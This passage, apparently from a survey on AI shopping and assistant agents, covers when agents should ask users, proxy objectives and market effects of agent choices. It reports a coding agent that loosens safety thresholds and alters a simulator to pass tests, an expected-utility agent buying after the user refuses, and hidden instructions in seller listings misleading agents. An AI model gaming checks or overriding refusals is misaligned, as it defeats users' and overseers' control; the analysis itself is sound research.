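Users sometimes approve things they don't want and refuse things they do. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, checking is worth 6 − 14e at 60% confidence and 9 − 11e at 90%:

| Agent's confidence | Buy without asking | Check, user never wrong | Check, user wrong 10% of the time | Check, user wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
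| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

If the agent is 90% confident that the user wants the purchase, and the user's answers have a 20% error rate, it shouldn't ask even if asking has no downside. More worryingly, an agent that maximises expected utility would buy even after the user said no, because a refusal lowers the chance that the user wants the purchase only to about 69%, and buying is worthwhile above 67%.

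This is sometimes the right conclusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch. But an adult who refuses a purchase usually expects the agent to obey, whatever it has calculated. A developer can guarantee this with ordinary code that always stops the purchase when the user refuses, just as code enforces the limits in a payment mandate.

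The paper also gives a general formula for an agent whose belief about the action's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from checking = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the user approves, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. P(correction) is the chance that the user overrules the agent's best guess. Checking with the user is worth more when the agent is unsure and the user's answers depend strongly on the action's value to them.

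In the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty about what the user wants matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty to keep the agent deferential did more harm when there were more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between an agent that is too sure of itself to accept correction and one that asks too often to be useful.

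Asking may also make people check less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still has unresolved problems. Suppose a user approves everything they want but also half of what they don't. If the agent is 60% confident, asking is then worth only 2, which doesn't make up for the interruption.

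### Updating a proxy that is always incomplete

A user can also correct an agent by updating its proxy while it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems on omitted attributes assumed a fixed proxy, prove that regular updates can help even if every version omits some attributes. Each version should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more of the shared resource would currently do the most good.

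In the earlier recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality (2 units each) and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being (6 each). The designer should therefore start with a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop the system. This keeps the total at its maximum of 20, whereas continuing to optimize the fixed proxy reduced it.

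The guarantee has several conditions:

- The agent must be efficient. It may lower an omitted attribute to raise one in the proxy, but it may not waste anything. Without this condition, it could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.
- The agent must change the world slowly compared with how often the user updates the proxy, so that the proxy doesn't go out of date between updates.
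- The user must know which attributes are most sensitive, and the proxy must match their utility when the omitted attributes stay at their current levels.
- Utility must be concave and the resource constraint convex, which roughly means that extra amounts bring no increasing returns.
- The user must remain able to change the proxy or switch the agent off.

Under these conditions, utility rises until the best omitted attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy. The result doesn't establish how large the gain will be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the optimum if the agent leaves all omitted attributes unchanged and the user always pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one.

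Weekly grocery orders fit this model fairly well. If the agent has been saving money by buying too few vegetables, the user can add vegetables to next week's proxy. A house purchase fits badly because it happens only once. In both cases the user has to notice what the agent is neglecting. That may be difficult for something like well-being, which the designers in the recommendation example left out because it was hard to measure.

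### How much information a very capable agent needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences before it could safely optimise a fixed objective. In their model, the designer sends the agent a message. The agent builds a proxy from the message, then brings about the attainable outcome that scores highest on that proxy. An outcome is everything that happens as a result, not just an item bought.

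They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that understands the world perfectly but optimises an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

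bits ≥ D(V, b) / p, with D(V, b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

Here b is the average result of optimising an arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for how much that result varies. D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Any particular outcome will usually be unattainable, so the agent also needs a list of roughly 1/p alternatives, where p is the largest chance that any single outcome is attainable.

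Suppose V is 0.5, b is 0.001, and no outcome can be attained with a probability above one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Each answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit, so nobody could provide that many bits by answering questions.

Their result on limiting an agent's capabilities, which they call Goldilocks' Law, considers an agent that chooses a distribution P over its possible policies to maximise

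λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P, P₀)

P₀ is the distribution an uninformed agent would use, KL measures how far P departs from it, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some value of λ do better than the uninformed agent. This requires only that some uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. A rough proxy can therefore help an agent choose among ordinary actions, though optimising it without limit would push the agent towards extreme actions. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and λ exist but doesn't show how to find them.

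### Whether this applies to a shopping agent with a budget cap

The bound is so large mainly because b and p are tiny, and neither is likely to be for an agent that buys groceries with a $100 prepaid card. Suppose doing nothing scores 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary objective, which wastes some of the money, scores 0.4. If the best-stocked product is available 90% of the time, the bound falls to about 0.03 bits. The amount of information is then no longer an obstacle, but a simple proxy could still be unsafe, because the formula gives only a minimum.

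The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This doesn't hold in shopping, where someone who likes one quiet hotel will probably like others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that grouping may not help if all the outcomes in a group tend to be unattainable together. That is plausible when the outcomes are complete future histories, but "a quiet hotel under $200" is attainable in most cities on most nights.

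Another assumption is that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can bring it about. In shops the two are related, because sellers stock what people want to buy. But sellers may also try to exploit the agent, so that relationship doesn't always help the user.

The budget cap protects only money, and only if the agent can't get round it. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that must reduce outages on an electricity grid and pass simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A very capable shopping agent with access to the user's email and bank account might find ways to spend beyond the card's limit. A cap therefore becomes a weaker answer to the argument as the agent's permissions approach the user's own.

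The theorem also covers only objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning preferences as it works, as in an assistance game, but they leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe.

### When an uncertain agent is confidently wrong

An agent that keeps a distribution over utility functions can still put almost all the probability on the wrong ones. Suppose it is 95% sure that users want the purchase in the earlier example, but only 60% of them do. It expects to gain 8.5 each time, so it never asks, and users lose 2 on average. If the agent gives the user's actual utility function a probability of zero, no evidence can raise that probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design has this weakness too, since it works only if its candidate functions include a good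 approximation to the true one.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a wrong prior can leave the user with no way to correct the agent. The paper's example uses building blocks, but train seats work equally well. Suppose a user books one seat and the agent books the other. The user wants either two window seats or one window and one aisle, and the agent assigns a 20% probability to the user wanting two window seats.

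If the user books a window seat, the agent reasons that someone who wants two window seats would always do this, while someone who wants one of each would do it half the time. The probability that the user wants two window seats rises to only one third, so the agent books an aisle seat. If the user books an aisle seat, the agent books a window seat. The user ends up with one of each whatever they do. This happens whenever that probability starts below one third, even if the agent assumes that the user chooses perfectly.

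Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is to treat the user as a teacher. A user who wants one aisle seat and one window seat, and knows how the agent reasons, will book the aisle seat first because that is the clearer signal. So if the user books a window seat first, the agent infers that they want two window seats and books the second. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works when each goal has its own signal, signalling doesn't reduce the user's utility, and the user chooses almost perfectly.

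The solution depends on users behaving this way. Suppose 80% of users want one of each, and they pick their first seat at random because they don't think about how the agent learns. An agent that assumes users are teaching it gives half of this group two window seats, so it is wrong for 40% of all users. The simpler agent is wrong only for the 20% who want two window seats. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that users still have more control over an agent that responds to their signals. In practice, a user can say "two window seats, please", which users in this model cannot do.

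### Tests of agents that assist and ask

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an assistance game so far. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an AI assistant helps a person build a house, but the assistant can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant predicts what the person will do next and which blocks are correct, and uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

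| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real people needed, and these people rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case it built walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

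These results show that assistance games can work with a very large number of possible goals, but the conditions were favourable. The assistant had trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was about right. The person had a definite plan, and either player could remove a misplaced block. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the method needs an accurate model of how people behave.

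Language models don't usually weigh asking against acting in this way. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four models on ambiguous requests with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. Without special instructions, the models nearly always guessed. The table shows how instructions changed GPT-5.4's behaviour on general-knowledge questions. The middle columns give averages per conversation.

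| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 25% |
| Detailed rules based on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39% |

Telling the model to ask prevented most wrong assumptions, but it then asked about things the user had already settled. For chart requests, the same instruction raised the share of conversations without problems from 20% to 30%. The detailed rules did best on all three kinds of task in the study, though most conversations still had at least one problem.

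Explicitly calculating the value of each question seems to work better than relying on instructions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent estimates this value much as Dong and colleagues' method does. On household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they were given more time to reason, so extra reasoning doesn't by itself make a model check more often.

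The calculation needs a figure for how much an interruption bothers the user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to adjust how often they ask questions based on numerical penalties, so that one model could serve both a user who wants to approve everything and one who hates interruptions. Someone still has to find out how much interruptions bother the particular user, and a simulated user who never tires of questions can't provide that figure.

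## Markets of agents with imperfect or strategically chosen utilities

The loss calculations so far took prices as given. But if millions of people delegate their shopping, their agents' choices will move prices, and sellers will adapt to the way the agents choose.

### Two distortions

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two distortions. In the first, the agent buys a worse bundle than the user could have had at the same prices. In the second, the agents' errors change total demand, so prices no longer reflect what people want.

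In the pantry example, suppose every user has $100 and values rice and beans equally, and farmers bring 50 pounds of each to market per user. If the agents spend an average share *a* of their budgets on rice, all the rice sells at 2*a* dollars per pound.

| Agents' weight on rice | Price of rice | Price of beans | Each user gets | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 (correct) | $1.00 | $1.00 | 50 lb of each | none |
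| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 60 lb of one, 40 lb of the other | 2% |
| All 0.6 | $1.20 | $0.80 | 50 lb of each | none at first |

In the second row the errors cancel, so prices are right, but each user still gets a slightly worse order. In the third row nobody loses at first, because there are only 50 pounds of each food per user to buy. But rice now costs 50% more than beans, so farmers have a reason to grow more of it. If they can replace beans with rice pound for pound, they will do so until both prices return to $1. Each user then gets 60 pounds of rice and 40 of beans, although everyone would prefer 50 of each.

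Economists usually expect competitive markets to avoid such waste. The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which a market reaches an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the theorem to economies with AI delegates. One added condition is that any gap between a delegate's objective and its user's welfare counts as a cost in the user's budget. The agents in the third row don't meet this condition because nobody accounts for their error.

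According to Hadfield and Koh, the second distortion disappears if each buyer is too small to affect prices and the agents' errors are independent and average zero. Suppose each agent's order is typically off by s pounds, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. For N users, the typical error in the average order is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a million users and errors that each have a standard deviation of 10 pounds, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.01 pounds if the errors are independent. If the correlation between users' errors is 0.25, it is 5 pounds, and adding more users hardly reduces it.

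Agents' errors are unlikely to be independent, because many users rely on the same few models. Meta's Muse placed about half of the agent orders that Forter counted in late November 2026, so a flaw in Muse would affect all of those orders at once.

### How alike shopping agents are

Different agents also make similar choices. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) describes a test of four agents by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company. Across 11,307 runs, when one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73% of the time. All four picked the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases.

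Agreement isn't necessarily an error, since the product may be good. The agents also responded to what users told them. They chose Canva in 78% of runs and never Adobe when asked for general graphic design software, but always chose Adobe when the request specified professional-level output. Shared defaults therefore matter most when users say little about what they want.

Position effects are clearer evidence of shared errors, because moving a product on the page doesn't make it better. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models shop on a mock website that showed eight products in two rows. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, then fitted a logit model to the choices. The table shows how much more a seller could charge after each change without becoming less likely to be chosen.

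| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Gain an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Double the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on columns: GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom. Such an update can suddenly shift demand between sellers even though no user's preferences have changed.

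A website could make these errors more independent by shuffling its listings separately for each user, so that no seller always had the best position. This would stop the bias from favouring particular products, but it wouldn't fully restore price competition, because sellers have less reason to cut their prices when agents choose partly by position.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents exchange messages with agents for restaurants or building contractors, receive proposals and pay. The leading models showed little preference for any position in the search results, but every model favoured the first proposal to arrive. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never chose the third. A business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from offering a better price.

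When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility also fell, by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

Newer models have improved in some ways. In the same market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted fake awards and hidden instructions in business descriptions, while these often misled the older GPT-4o. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit, still found a strong bias towards options that came first, and found that different models responded to sellers' cues in partly the same ways.

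### When searching many clones does worse than meeting two people

Agents can search far more options than people can, which might make up for some of the agents' errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) uses a model to examine when it does. Her main example is dating, but she also applies the model to hiring and house-hunting.

The model represents each person as a point whose coordinates are k attributes. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is at a random point inside it, and a closer match is better. The searcher can either meet m people and choose the closest, or use a platform that compares AI clones, which are copies of people with a random error in every attribute. The platform matches the searcher with the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's own.

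With one attribute, searching clones works well. The best match among m people is on average 1/(m + 1) away, so if the typical error is 0.05, the searcher would have to meet 17 people to do better than an unlimited search of clones. Searching more clones can't bring the expected distance arbitrarily close to zero, as meeting more people can, because two clones can match perfectly when the people they represent don't.

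With enough attributes, meeting two people beats an unlimited search of clones. Almost everyone in a high-dimensional ball is close to its edge, so real differences in distance are tiny, and random errors mostly determine which clone appears closest. In Liang's simulation, with a typical error of about 0.22 per attribute, two meetings beat a search of 10,000 clones once there are about 150 attributes.

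But at that point, both methods the theorem compares, including the two meetings, do little better than chance. With 150 attributes, a random stranger is on average 0.993 away, and the better of two is 0.990 away. Even an error-free search of 10,000 people would only reduce the average distance to about 0.94.

The result also depends on how the model adds attributes. The radius stays at 1, so with 150 attributes the searcher and a stranger typically differ by only about 0.08 on each. The clones' errors don't shrink, so they are nearly three times as large as the differences they should reveal. If each attribute instead ranged from −1 to 1 regardless of how many others there were, searching 10,000 clones with the same errors would be worth about as much as meeting 60 people, even with a very large number of attributes. Liang acknowledges that the proofs need specific assumptions, but expects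 the underlying mechanism to be more general.

In practice, the attributes must also all affect the match and not be predictable from one another, and people must judge accurately in person. The condition on attributes seems more plausible for a spouse than for a house, where size, price and location probably account for much of the value.

### When distorted choices help buyers

In the cases so far, the agents' errors have hurt users or left them no better off. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) shows that distorted choices can also help buyers by lowering prices. The paper is about advertising that raises what people are willing to pay, and Hadfield and Koh apply its logic to AI agents.

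Suppose a company sells an app that costs nothing to supply, and users' values for it are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The most profitable single price is $50. Half the users buy, so the company earns an average of $25 per user and users gain an average of $12.50, counting those who don't buy.

Now suppose that every user who values the app at between about $7 and $27 has an agent that acts as if the app were worth exactly $27. At a price of $27, about 93% of users buy, and the company again earns $25 per potential user, so it is willing to charge that price. Measured by their true values, users now gain almost $25 on average, about twice as much as before, not counting whatever it took to distort the agents' choices.

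A user who values the app at $80 saves $23 from this distortion, but one who values it at $10 pays $27 and loses $17. The second user would rather have an accurate agent and let other people's agents bring the price down. If everyone in that position switched to an accurate agent, the price would go back to $50. So the distortion would probably occur only if a developer or platform controlled many agents at once.

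The designer could also use that control to hurt users. If the designer chooses the distortion to maximise the seller's profit, the price in Dai and Koh's example rises to about $82. Random errors are unlikely to produce the helpful pattern, which requires overvaluing the app for some users by exactly the right amount.

### When sellers respond to an accurate agent

Even an agent with the user's exact utility function can leave users worse off, because sellers set different prices when agents choose. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. Without AI, shoppers see only the two products a platform hosts, and they give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI agent sees all three products and picks the best one for the user.

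Suppose the products are apps that the keenest user values at $200, $180 and $100. Other users value them proportionally less, down to zero, and supplying them costs nothing. In this market, price is what stands out, so suppose that shoppers without an agent give quality half its proper weight. The model then gives these results:

| Apps on the platform | Price of the best app without AI | With the agent | Average gain per user without AI | With the agent |
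|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low quality | $28.57 | $12.59 | $71.43 | $88.88 |
| High and middle quality | $6.45 | $12.59 | $93.55 | $88.88 |

The agent makes the same choices in both rows, but the competition it replaces is different. In the first row, the agent adds the middle-quality app, a close rival to the best one, and the best app's price falls by more than half. In the second row, the best and middle-quality apps were already competing for shoppers who cared too much about price. The agent gives quality its full weight, so the best app can charge more for its advantage. The agent also adds the low-quality app to the market, but that app is too weak a rival to keep the best app's price down.

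Guo and colleagues also study an assistant that shows the user the two best options and lets them choose. Some users end up worse off than without AI, even when the best option has become cheaper. These users bought the high-quality product when the alternative was the low-quality one. The high-quality product's extra cost stands out more when it is shown next to the middle-quality product, so they switch to the middle-quality one and lose more in quality than they save. An assistant that aims to help these users has to consider how they will compare the options it shows, as well as how good each option is.

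### Why a user might give an agent a different utility function

If sellers respond to how an agent chooses, a user may gain by giving the agent preferences that differ from the user's own. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (Li 2026) describes a mild version of this. Suppose a user doesn't yet know how much an app will be worth to them, and every value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. Before finding out, the user commits the agent not to buy if the value turns out to be between $65 and $75. The seller knows this rule but not the value.

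Raising the price from $45 to $50 would normally earn the seller more, but the rule removes some of the buyers who would have paid $50, so the seller charges $45 instead. The user's expected gain rises from $12.50 to about $12.63, and the best possible rule raises it to about $13.40. The rule works only if the user can't break it, because a user who finds that the app is worth $70 to them and costs $45 will want to buy it even when the rule forbids it.

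Bargaining gives users a stronger reason to choose utility functions for their agents that differ from their own. Suppose two users' agents have to divide $100, and neither user gets anything without a deal. Assume the agents agree on the split that maximises the product of their gains in utility, a solution John Nash proposed in 1950. A faithful agent has its user's own utility function, u(x) = x, where x is the number of dollars the user gets. A stubborn agent has u(x) = x − 60 and assigns no deal a utility of 0, so it prefers no deal to getting less than $60.

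Two faithful agents splitting $100 maximise x(100 − x), where x is the first user's share, so each user gets $50. If only the first agent is stubborn and insists on at least $60, they maximise (x − 60)(100 − x), which gives its user $80. If both agents insist on at least $60, the talks fail because no split gives both users that much.

| First user's agent | Second user's agent is faithful | Second user's agent is stubborn |
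|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $50 each | $20 for the first, $80 for the second |
| Stubborn | $80 for the first, $20 for the second | nothing for either |

A user who expects to face a faithful agent gains $30 by sending a stubborn one, but a user who knows that the other agent is stubborn should send a faithful one and take the $20. Each user therefore wants to commit first. If they choose at the same time and neither has an advantage, in equilibrium each sends a stubborn agent 60% of the time. Talks then fail 36% of the time, and each user gets $32 on average instead of $50.

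Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that people can gain an advantage by leaving the bargaining to someone with different incentives. This works only if the other side knows about those incentives and believes that the user won't overrule the agent. If the user would step in to accept $30 when talks stall, the agent's refusal to accept it is only a bluff. People can hire tough human negotiators, but they can't choose those negotiators' preferences exactly. Hadfield and Koh warn that users could choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely, which could lead to a race to the bottom in which both sides lose.

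Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that when company owners choose how to reward their managers, the kind of competition determines whether both owners lose. When companies compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner gains by rewarding sales as well as profit, because an aggressive manager makes the rival cut back. But when both owners do this, both earn less than if they had rewarded profit alone. When companies compete on price, owners instead want managers who care less about sales. Prices rise, and both companies earn more at their customers' expense. Shops that choose objectives for their pricing agents could have the same incentive.

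A platform could try to prevent the harmful cases by limiting which agents people may use. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two parties to a contract choose their agents. Each can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second party can add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Individual incentives lead both to choose cheap models and the second to add the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, though the second party loses slightly.

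Banning stubborn agents would be harder, because a platform can't easily tell whether an agent's minimum price is a bargaining tactic or the user's real limit. In the used-car experiment described earlier, the seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, so an agent that refused any lower offer was representing its user faithfully.
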